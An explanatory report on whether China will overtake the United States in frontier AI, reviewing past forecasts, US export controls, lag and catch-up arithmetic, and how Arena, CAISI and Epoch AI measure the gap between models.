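# Will China overtake the United States in AI? How the forecasts have been argued

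## What would it mean for China to take the lead in AI?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence models. These models are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text, code and images to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Models among the most capable at a given time are called frontier models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. Yet since 2017 politicians, investors and executives have repeatedly predicted that China will take the lead within a few years. To judge those predictions, we need to know what China would be leading in and what would have to happen for it to get there.

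### The developers

Three American companies lead AI development: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), and Google (Gemini). Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts these three with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Some are large technology companies, such as Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Tencent, and ByteDance (which owns TikTok). Others are start-ups, chiefly DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai, which makes the GLM models).

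The Chinese companies have much smaller AI businesses than their American rivals. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the leading six together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users.

Most Chinese developers also give away the weights of their best models. The weights, or parameters, are the billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and train it further for their own purposes. Alibaba released more than 100 of these open-weight models from one Qwen generation in 2024. The strongest American models are closed. They are available only through their makers' services, which lets the makers charge for each use and cut off customers who abuse the models. *U.S. Technological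 Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) traces the Chinese preference for openness partly to American restrictions, because developers who can run and adapt a model locally depend less on technology that foreigners control.

The split between open and closed models does not exactly match the split between China and the United States. The American company Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, and Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) reported that Chinese laboratories seemed to be starting to keep their best models to themselves, though two months later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, then by far the largest open-weight model. The gap between open and closed models therefore does not measure how far China trails the United States, though people often quote it as if it did.

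### China's plan and the American export controls

China's government made its ambition official on July 20, 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), has three steps. By 2020, Chinese AI was to be in step with the most advanced countries, with a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, some Chinese technologies and applications were to reach a world-leading level, and the core industry was to exceed 400 billion yuan. By 2030, China is to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

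People who argue that China is about to win often cite its 2030 goal, but China could miss it. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many American claims about China's position mistake stated ambitions for actual capabilities. The plan's targets also have little to do with frontier models. They concern research standing, industrial output and the spread of applications, so building the world's best model would be neither necessary nor enough to meet them. Most people measured progress in AI this way at the time. As late as 2021, Stanford HAI, a university institute that publishes an annual index of AI progress, compared the two countries by papers, citations, skills and investment. China had just passed the United States in its share of AI journal citations, while American private funding was still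 more than double the Chinese total.

Since 2022, the United States has tried to limit China's supply of compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI models. Its export controls restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, including extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print chip patterns and are made only by ASML of the Netherlands. The Commerce Department's export office issued the first broad rule on October 7, 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then made versions for China that fell just under the limits, and a year after the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those too. In 2024 the United States added controls on more chipmaking tools and on high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need. In January 2025 the Biden administration added a worldwide licensing scheme,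 the AI Diffusion Rule, to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. The Trump administration dropped that scheme. It first required a license for Nvidia's H20 chip and then, in August 2025, approved its sale in return for 15% of the proceeds, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the stronger H200, subject to case-by-case licensing and a 25% tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Beijing, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, has restricted imports of the H200. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping it to China and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).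 That month Washington also acted to limit Chinese companies' renting of computing power. Under the new rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power.

### Three meanings of "the lead"

A country might lead in AI by having the best models, the most compute, or the widest use of AI, and it can lead in one of these without leading in the others.

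A country needs compute both to develop AI models and to run them. Compute determines how many copies of a model a country can run at once, so if two countries had equally good models, the one with most of the chips would be more powerful. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones.

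Some forecasts of a Chinese lead are about adoption, which is harder to measure. Jin and colleagues argue that leadership depends partly on whose models other people build on. They found that Chinese and American researchers work with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, but that those models hardly appear in American patents. Anthropic divides the competition into model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political resilience. It ranks intelligence first, but concedes that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by spreading them faster.

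What follows is mainly about the best models, because most of the alarm and much of American policy concern them. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, its own model from spring 2026, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities without human help. The company argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Anthropic has an obvious interest here, because it competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for tighter export controls, but the point about first access doesn't depend on who makes it. The size of the lead also matters in the debate about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI by law or agreement. In a passage that Qian quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much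 as they are ahead.

Qian complains that the American debate conflates the inputs to AI progress (talent, electricity and data) with its results (sales, downloads and adoption). People cite a Chinese strength in any of the six as evidence that China is catching up at the frontier.

A change of lead in models, or flip for short, means that the most capable models come from China and continue to for longer than one release. A single release isn't enough because models improve in jumps, weeks or months apart, and a new one can top some rankings for a while whatever the underlying trend. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and it came first in an independent ranking of web-page design. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the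 US Frontier?* that Moonshot's list had no serious mathematics tests and none on cybersecurity. On a broader measure, Kimi K3 was still months behind.

### Lag and catch-up time

"Months behind" can mean either the lag or the catch-up time. The lag is how many months ago the leader first had a model as capable as the follower's best model is now. It can be measured, because both models exist and anyone with access can test them. The catch-up time is a forecast of how many months the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. Recent estimates of China's lag cluster around six or seven months.

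The two numbers are equal only if the follower covers the same ground as fast as the leader did. scaling01 worked through a case in which they differ, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Kimi K3's score put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, level with American models of about February 2026. Mythos Preview, with a much higher estimated score, came out in April, so American models had taken only about two months to get from one level to the other. Chinese trend lines reached the Mythos level between late December 2026 and early March 2027, about nine to eleven months after Mythos Preview's launch and five to eight months after Kimi K3's. The lag did not reflect the jump to Mythos because it depends only on when American models passed Kimi K3's level.

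Both numbers normally rest on released models, and a laboratory may have better ones that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before selected partners got it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that could perform at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and that it planned to hold back for months, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Chinese laboratories seem to release their models sooner after finishing them. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead, though this is one writer's estimate and nobody outside the companies can check it. Chinese models will also appear to be catching up if American companies start holding models back for longer, even when nothing has changed inside the laboratories,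 and scaling01 suspects that this explains part of Kimi K3's good showing.

### What a forecast of a flip has to assume

Suppose the follower lags by g months and from now on progresses s times as fast as the leader. Capability can be dated by when the leader reached it, so that today the leader stands at 0 and the follower at −g. After t months the leader stands at t and the follower at st − g. The two are level when st − g = t, which gives

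t = g/(s − 1).

A follower seven months behind catches up in 35 months if it is 20% faster than the leader (s = 1.2) and in 14 months if it is 50% faster (s = 1.5). It never catches up if both move at the same speed. The table gives the months to parity for the smallest, average and largest lags that Epoch AI has found for Chinese models since 2023.

| Follower's relative speed (s) | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 14 months |
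|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 or less | never | never | never |
| 1.1 | 40 | 70 | 140 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 35 | 70 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 14 | 28 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 7 | 14 |

We therefore can't predict a flip from a small gap alone. A follower 14 months behind that moves at 1.5 times the leader's speed will overtake sooner than one four months behind that moves at 1.1 times. If the lag holds steady at seven months for years, s is about 1, and the follower could keep matching every American model seven months late indefinitely. The common and quite plausible prediction that China will soon have a model as good as today's best American one is about catch-up time. It doesn't imply a flip, because the American developers will have advanced by then.

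The time to parity is proportional to g, so any error in g changes it by the same percentage. If unreleased models make the true lag nine months instead of seven, parity at s = 1.2 takes 45 months instead of 35. Taking the lead takes longer than reaching parity. At the same speed, a follower that starts seven months behind needs 50 months to get three months ahead.

The value of s is hard to estimate because forecasters have only a short run of releases to work from, and the estimate depends on the test they use. The analyst scaling01 fitted trend lines to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that Chinese models were improving faster and would pass the American ones in late 2027. The same analyst's trend lines for the ECI never crossed.

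There is also little reason to expect s to stay fixed, because some of a follower's speed comes from following. A follower can train its model on the outputs of another model, which is called distillation (or adversarial distillation, if the other model's owner forbids it). It can also read about methods that the leader has already shown to work, and buy training data a few months later at a fraction of the price. Together these practices are called fast-following, which ChinaTalk compares to cycling in another rider's slipstream. The benefit shrinks as the gap closes and disappears once the follower is in front, so the speed that Chinese developers manage when they are seven months behind may be out of their reach when they are one month behind. Anyone who extends a closing trend until the lines cross is assuming that something else, such as more chips or better research, will replace the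 benefit of following before then.

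## How did earlier forecasts of a Chinese lead turn out?

Since 2017, forecasters have been setting dates for China to catch up with the United States in AI. Chinese models had not clearly caught up by any of the dates that have passed. People who thought China was years behind were also wrong, and the most accurate forecast was about academic papers.

### Five more years

Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, made one of the first forecasts in November 2017, at a conference of the think tank CNAS. He assumed that the American lead would last another five years but that China would close the gap fast. He thought the two countries would "kind of be at the same level, possibly," by the end of that time, according to the transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017). He found it hard to see how China could have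 passed the United States by then.

Schmidt was therefore forecasting possible parity in late 2022, but the press reported a stronger claim. Earlier in the talk, he had summarized China's new AI plan as aiming to match the United States by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate by 2030. The Defense One headline *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented the 2025 goal as his own prediction. His summary had itself overstated the plan's target for that year, which covered only some technologies.

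Schmidt based his forecast partly on China's talent and enthusiasm. He said Chinese programmers were winning many of the top places in coding contests, and that China's leading computer scientists had all turned up when Google's Go-playing program played in Wuzhen. He also argued that the United States was holding itself back, because it had no national AI strategy, the Trump administration had proposed cuts to research funding, and immigration rules were keeping talented people out. Schmidt had an interest in the remedies, and said openly that he wanted the computer scientists America was turning away to work for Google.

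In November 2022, five years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and no Chinese company had an equivalent. The next year Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, launched its Ernie Bot at an event that showed only prerecorded examples (Toner, Xiao and Ding, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, 2023). Jeffrey Ding also found that Chinese laboratories took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model (*What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Asterisk). Schmidt was right that the American lead would last five years, but wrong, or at least early, in predicting parity at the end of that period.

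Kai-Fu Lee went further, telling a San Francisco conference in September 2018 that China would take the lead in five years, according to The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig*. Lee had run Google's business in China and then founded Sinovation Ventures, which invests in AI start-ups in both countries and so stood to gain from enthusiasm about Chinese ones. *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Chandler, 2018) summarized the forecast in Lee's book *AI Superpowers*, also published that September, as "within a decade". The ten-year deadline falls in 2028, but the five-year deadline passed in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was six months old and every model at the frontier was American.

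Lee's shorter deadline of five years was very demanding. If China started one and a half to two years behind, as it was with GPT-3, it had to progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the United States over those five years just to draw level.

### Why language models upset Lee's theory

Lee did have a theory of why China would speed up. He divided the history of AI into an age of discovery, when the advantage lies with brilliant researchers who make breakthroughs, and an age of implementation, when the main methods are known and competent engineers can turn them into products. Lee thought the age of implementation had begun. He conceded that the United States still dominated research, but on his theory that would matter less and less.

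Lee expected data to matter most. As Chandler explains the argument, China had more than 800 million internet users, who did more of their daily business by phone than Americans did and so produced richer records of each person. They also seemed readier to trade privacy for convenience. Lee also counted on state support and on fierce competition between Chinese companies, whose staff often worked from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six or seven days a week. He cited five private start-ups worth over a billion dollars each as evidence of China's progress, among them Megvii, a leader in facial recognition, and Bitmain, which made chips for mining cryptocurrency.

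The theory suited the AI of 2018. Facial recognition improves with more pictures of faces, and the Chinese state had an enormous supply. Helen Toner of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, told The Washington Post that the Chinese government had opened its facial-recognition data to companies and encouraged them, while companies in democratic countries had invested less in such technology. Research was divided in the same way. Among highly cited papers up to 2019, CSET found that China's were disproportionately concentrated in computer vision and in applications to surveillance and industry, while American papers clustered around new algorithms, including transformers, the type of neural network used in today's language models.

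Language models contradicted several of Lee's assumptions. The age of discovery had not ended, because researchers had yet to find out how much a transformer could do if they trained it on enough text. American laboratories found out first. Records of what people buy and where they go were also of little use for training language models, which learn mainly from text. Much of that text is on the public internet, where having more customers is no advantage. Fortune (2024) argued that China was at a disadvantage because the Chinese-language internet behind the state's firewall holds less information than the open one. That probably overstates the disadvantage, since Chinese developers also train on English text.

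Training a language model also takes a great deal of compute, and China made few of the necessary chips. Toner, Xiao and Ding found 17 Chinese language models that had used Nvidia's chips and only three that had used Chinese ones. State support also became less of a clear advantage, because a chatbot can embarrass the Communist Party in a way that a facial recognition system cannot, and its maker is responsible for what it writes. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that China's models were not even allowed to count to 10, because they would have to pass eight and nine, a reminder of the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

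Ding had objected to the theory before language models proved it wrong. Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, reported Ding's view that people were exaggerating China's prowess, when the conventional wisdom was that China was close to leading the world. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?*, Ding complained that people picked out fields where China might be ahead, such as smart surveillance, and assumed it was ahead everywhere else. He agreed with Lee that China had better access to data, but found it behind on every other measure.

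Still, "implementation" describes what Chinese laboratories have done since then quite well. They have quickly adopted advances made by others, which has brought China close behind the United States but not ahead of it.

### Counting papers and patents

In March 2019 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, published a much more precise forecast, Cady and Etzioni's *China May Overtake US in AI Research*. It took more than two million AI papers published up to the end of 2018, ranked each year's papers by citations and counted how many of the most-cited ones came from each country. The American share of the top 10% had fallen from 47% in 1982 to 29% in 2018, while China's had climbed to 26.5%. Cady and Etzioni fitted straight lines to the last five years of data and projected that China would pass the United States in the most-cited half of papers in 2019, in the top 10%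 in 2020 and in the top 1% by 2025.

The forecast used a rough method. It classed any institution with a web address ending in .com or .edu as American, so some papers from Chinese companies such as Alibaba were credited to the United States. The forecast still did well. CSET found that China had caught up with the United States in the top 5% of papers in 2019. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, which used a different database, found China ahead in the top 10% by 2022.

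The prediction for the top 1% is harder to settle, because papers take years to collect citations. The closest test is the count of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). American researchers contributed to 64 of them in 2021, 58 in 2022, 50 in 2023 and 46 in 2024. Chinese researchers contributed to 33, 34, 34 and 41. The American lead therefore shrank from 31 papers to five. The count covers a much smaller group of papers than Cady and Etzioni's prediction, since the top 1% of the roughly 258,000 AI publications of 2024 would be about 2,600 papers.

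Cady and Etzioni wrote about research, but newspapers quickly reported their result as one about AI in general. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, ran the AFP news agency's report under the headline "Researchers: China is overtaking United States in artificial intelligence". Two years earlier, the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* had similarly treated China's research output as a sign that it would soon lead in development.

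Papers are now poor evidence of who builds the best models, because the companies that build them publish little. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced almost 92% of the notable AI models of 2025. In 2024 they wrote only six of the 100 most-cited papers, down from 19 in 2022. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of some of their leading models or what went into training them. China has largely overtaken the United States in research papers, but that doesn't mean it has done so in models.

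Patents are no better as a measure, because a writer can put either country far ahead by choosing whether to count patents or citations. China received 74% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States 12%. But between 2010 and 2024, American patents drew 52% of the citations from later patents and Chinese ones 30%. About 44% of Chinese AI patents have never been cited, compared with 19% of American ones. Citations are a doubtful measure too, because inventors everywhere favor patents from their own country.

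In December 2019 the research firm Tortoise Intelligence combined many such measures in its Global AI Index, which scored 54 countries on talent, infrastructure, operating environment, research, development, government strategy and commercial ventures. The United States scored 100 points, and China came second with 58.3. Zhang reported in *Second-place China to overtake the US in global AI race* that the firm had concluded that China was growing fastest and, on its current trajectory, would take first place in five to ten years.

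To overtake the United States, China's score would have to grow about 11% a year faster than the American one for five years, or 5.5% faster for ten. The index covered 12 months, a short base for such a projection. The forecast's window runs from December 2024 to December 2029, so it could still come true by the index's measure. Even then, a country could move up the index by announcing strategies and public spending. China had promised $22 billion of the $35 billion that governments had publicly earmarked for AI over the following decade.

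### Forecasts that erred the other way

After ChatGPT's release, many observers concluded that China was far behind. Toner, Xiao and Ding argued this in Foreign Affairs in June 2023. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones, and they concluded that China trailed by "years, not months". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others were warning that regulation might let China get ahead, and the three wanted to show that the United States could regulate AI without letting that happen.

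Much of their criticism was sound. In 2021 Forbes had marveled at WuDao 2.0, a Chinese system with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. The critics pointed out that it combined several models, which inflated the count, and that more parameters don't make a model better unless the data and compute grow too. They also argued that Chinese laboratories relied so heavily on foreign research that their progress would slow if progress abroad did.

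But the gap was smaller than they thought, or it shrank very soon afterward. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so if China had been two or three years behind, its laboratories would have matched it between March 2025 and March 2026. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Epoch AI scores it at 139.3 on its capabilities index, compared with 125.8 for the original GPT-4. The longest gap Epoch has measured since 2023 is 14 months. The article's estimate rested on conversations with researchers, and it was higher than the one and a half to two years that Ding had obtained by comparing test results.

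Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, made a similar estimate in early 2024, when he said that China was at least two years behind in generative AI. Alibaba makes such models itself, so he had no obvious reason to play down their quality. Fortune's correspondent agreed with him after attending a big AI conference in Shanghai that July, six months before DeepSeek released R1.

R1 surprised so many people that some met to discuss why they had been wrong. In *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a web forum discussion, one contributor noted that DeepSeek's models had not advanced the frontier of what AI can do, although they may have advanced what it can do for a given cost. Given that distinction, Toner, Xiao and Ding were right in their main conclusion that China was not about to surge ahead, even though they misjudged the size of the gap.

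### Parity in 2025

By April 2025 opinion had swung back. Lennart Heim, who led research on compute at a center of the think tank RAND, wrote that China would "likely match" American model capabilities that year. Heim supported export controls, and he wrote *Chinese AI Will Match America's* partly to prepare readers for news that he thought they would misread as proof that the controls had failed.

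He argued first that many chips had got past the export controls. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had unknowingly made about three million chip dies, the silicon cores of processors, for the Chinese company Huawei, which had ordered them through another firm. Together the dies had as much computing power as about a million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies had also bought Nvidia chips that fell just under the limits and had stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory for several years. He also argued that even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train their best models, so a country with far fewer chips could still train one excellent model. It could not run as many copies of the model, however, and he thought the number of copies mattered more.

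We can check the forecast against Epoch AI's scores at the end of the year. Each range is Epoch's confidence interval for that score.

| Model | Country | Release | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 139.3 | 136.9–141.2 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | United States | April 2025 | 146.8 | 144.5–148.8 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | China | September 2025 | 145.3 | 139.8–153.2 |
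| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | China | November 2025 | 145.1 | 142.8–147.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | United States | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–159.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 144.6 | 141.0–147.2 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | United States | December 2025 | 152.0 | 148.8–157.2 |

On this index, Heim was wrong. Three Chinese companies finished the year at about 145, slightly below what OpenAI's o3 had scored in April, the month of his forecast. The ranges overlap, so the Chinese models may have been as good as o3, but even then they would have been almost eight months behind. Only Qwen3-Max, which has a very wide range, could conceivably have been level with GPT-5.2. Chinese models improved by about six points between January and December, but the gap did not close. It was 7.4 points in April, between o3 and R1, and 8.7 in December, between Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. That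 1.3-point increase is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so we can't say that the gap widened.

Heim's forecast did better on another measure. According to Stanford HAI (2026), R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, two months before he wrote, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7%. Heim had not said which test should decide whether he was right, so someone who preferred this measure could call his forecast nearly right.

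### The recurring faults

| Forecast | Basis | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt: possible parity | Talent, research policy | November 2022 | No parity |
| Lee: Chinese lead | Data, engineers, state support | September 2023 | No lead |
| Cady and Etzioni: more of the most-cited papers | Five-year trend in citations | 2020 (top 10%), 2025 (top 1%) | Top 10%: China ahead by 2022. Top 1%: unsettled |
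| Tortoise: first place in its index | Growth on seven indicators | December 2024 to December 2029 | Still open |
| Heim: models that match American ones | Access to enough chips | December 2025 | Wrong on Epoch's index, close on another measure |

Most early forecasters looked at what goes into AI or at what universities publish, and none tested models against each other. This was partly unavoidable, because no general-purpose model existed to test in 2018. But researchers kept using these measures after such models appeared. The China Leadership Monitor criticized a later report by Schmidt and the political scientist Graham Allison for judging the contest by research and development, arguing that this made China look stronger than it was. In 2025, *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* still measured a country's dominance in research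 by its share of publications, though it acknowledged that volume doesn't capture quality.

Extending a short trend worked for Cady and Etzioni because tens of thousands of researchers write papers, and the number of papers changes slowly. The method is less reliable for frontier models, because only a handful of companies make them and one release can change the gap by months. Toner, Xiao and Ding had good evidence that Chinese models were poor in early 2023, but wrongly assumed they would stay that way.

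Schmidt, Lee and Heim never said exactly what China would have to achieve for their forecasts to come true. This made it easy for newspapers to exaggerate Schmidt's forecast, and it leaves Heim's open to argument. Cady and Etzioni defined their terms carefully enough for anyone to check their forecast later, but they forecast only a lead in research papers.

The forecasters were also right about some things. Schmidt told an American audience in 2017 not to look down on Chinese engineers, and China closed in quickly after the five years in his forecast had passed. Since 2023 its models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. Lee predicted that the differences between China and the United States would look small compared with their lead over everyone else. By Stanford HAI's first count, American organizations released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organizations released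 30, while South Korea came third with five.

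## How is the gap between American and Chinese models measured?

In spring 2026 two American institutions measured how far Chinese models trailed American ones. Their results differ sharply but are compatible, because the institutions measured different things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compared models by which answers people liked better. It reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March and that the gap had "effectively closed". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), which tests AI models for the US government, measured which tasks the models could complete. On May 1 it put the strongest Chinese model it had ever evaluated about eight months behind.

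### What the 2.7% means

Stanford HAI took its figure from the Arena, a website where users type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like the Elo ratings of chess players. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rating, 1,503. The top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of 1,464.

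Elo ratings predict who will win. If one model's rating is d points above another's, the chance that a voter prefers its answer is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With d = 39, P is 0.556, so voters would choose Claude's answer over ByteDance's about 56% of the time, which is a modest advantage.

The percentage is much less informative. The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so the Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating, or subtract 1,000, and still predict the same votes. Adding the points would make the American lead 1.6%, while subtracting them would make it 8.4%. Percentages suit quantities with a true zero, such as money or weight, but a rating of zero doesn't mean that a model has no ability. *General capability*, an essay on the difficulty of putting AI progress on a scale, argues that Elo differences are meaningful as chances of winning but don't translate into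 anything else.

Even the 56% is weak evidence of how much more one model can do than another. In May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 led the best open-weight model on the Arena, Vicuna-13B, by 174 points. Vicuna was a far smaller model from a university group, but by the formula, voters would still have preferred its answers 27% of the time. Many of the questions people ask probably don't need a frontier model. If both models answer well, voters choose by taste, and if the question is very hard, they may not be able to tell which answer is correct.

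Developers can also tailor a model to the Arena. Stanford HAI cites research by Singh and colleagues showing that extra training on Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from the Arena, and that developers who can privately test several versions of a model gain an advantage. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using specialized versions of Llama 4 to climb the rankings, an accusation the company disputed.

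People who quote the number rarely repeat these cautions. Wilkins (2026) quoted the 2.7% in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*, an article for the news site Futurism, even though the figure was an American lead. Most of the article's case for China rested on papers, patents and industrial robots.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on April 24, on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public. One was PortBench, written by CAISI, in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language. The other was ARC-AGI-2 semi-private, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. It is called semi-private because a few outside parties may have seen the puzzles.

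| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Natural science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Natural science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
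| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| **CAISI's overall rating** | | **1260** | **999** | **800** |

A plain average of these percentages would treat a point gained on an easy test like a point gained on a hard one. CAISI instead used item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and university exams. It estimates how able each student is and how difficult each question is at the same time, from the record of who answered what correctly. CAISI treated the models as students and the tasks as questions. In the version it chose, a model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty δ with probability

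p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ). If we divide one model's odds on a task by another's, the difficulty cancels out and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). A single number therefore describes the gap between two models on every task.

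CAISI scaled the scores so that every 200 points triple a model's odds of completing a given task. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best public model at the time, scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds were 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) uses the same kind of scale, but the odds increase tenfold for every 400 points, so the same 460-point gap would make them about 14 times as high.

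The gap affects success rates more on difficult tasks than on simple ones, where it is easy to miss. If DeepSeek's model completes a task 10% of the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will complete it 58% of the time. A 50% success rate becomes 93%, and a 90% rate becomes 99%.

The scores on individual benchmarks look much closer. On PortBench, GPT-5.5's odds were only about 4.5 times DeepSeek's. The formula partly explains this, because a benchmark mixes tasks that both models can do, tasks that neither can do, and some in between. Only the tasks in between separate the models, and the rest shrink the difference in their average scores. But the formula also assumes that a model's advantage is the same in every field, which these results hardly support. DeepSeek's model beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, but clearly lost on cybersecurity, PortBench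 and the puzzles.

To express the gap in months, CAISI plotted each country's best models by release date. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released a little over eight months earlier, in August 2025. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's rating a margin of error of 28 points, which reflects how well the statistical model fits the results but not how much the ratings might have differed with other benchmarks.

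CAISI and the Arena both rated Claude Opus 4.6, the Arena's leader, so we can roughly compare their results. CAISI rated it 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means its odds of completing a task were three times as high. On the Arena, its odds of winning a vote against ByteDance's model were only 1.25 to 1. The two comparisons use different Chinese models, but it isn't surprising that a lead on difficult work shrinks when ordinary users vote on ordinary questions.

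### How Epoch AI combines results from many tests

CAISI tested a fairly small group of models on its current benchmarks. Comparing models over several years is harder, because old benchmarks become too easy and few models have been tested on all the same ones. Epoch's combined score, the ECI, addresses this by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. If one model was tested on benchmarks A and B, and another on B and C, their results on B help place A and C on the same scale. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

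The formula is CAISI's with one addition. Epoch AI expects model m to score

σ(α(C − D))

on a benchmark, where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near that level, while WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

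Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives each model a range of plausible scores. It then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with the Arena, the zero is arbitrary, so calling a nine-point gap a 6% lead would be meaningless. *General capability* compares the index to IQ because the modeling assumptions determine the size of each step, so ten points at the bottom of the scale may not be the same improvement as ten points at the top.

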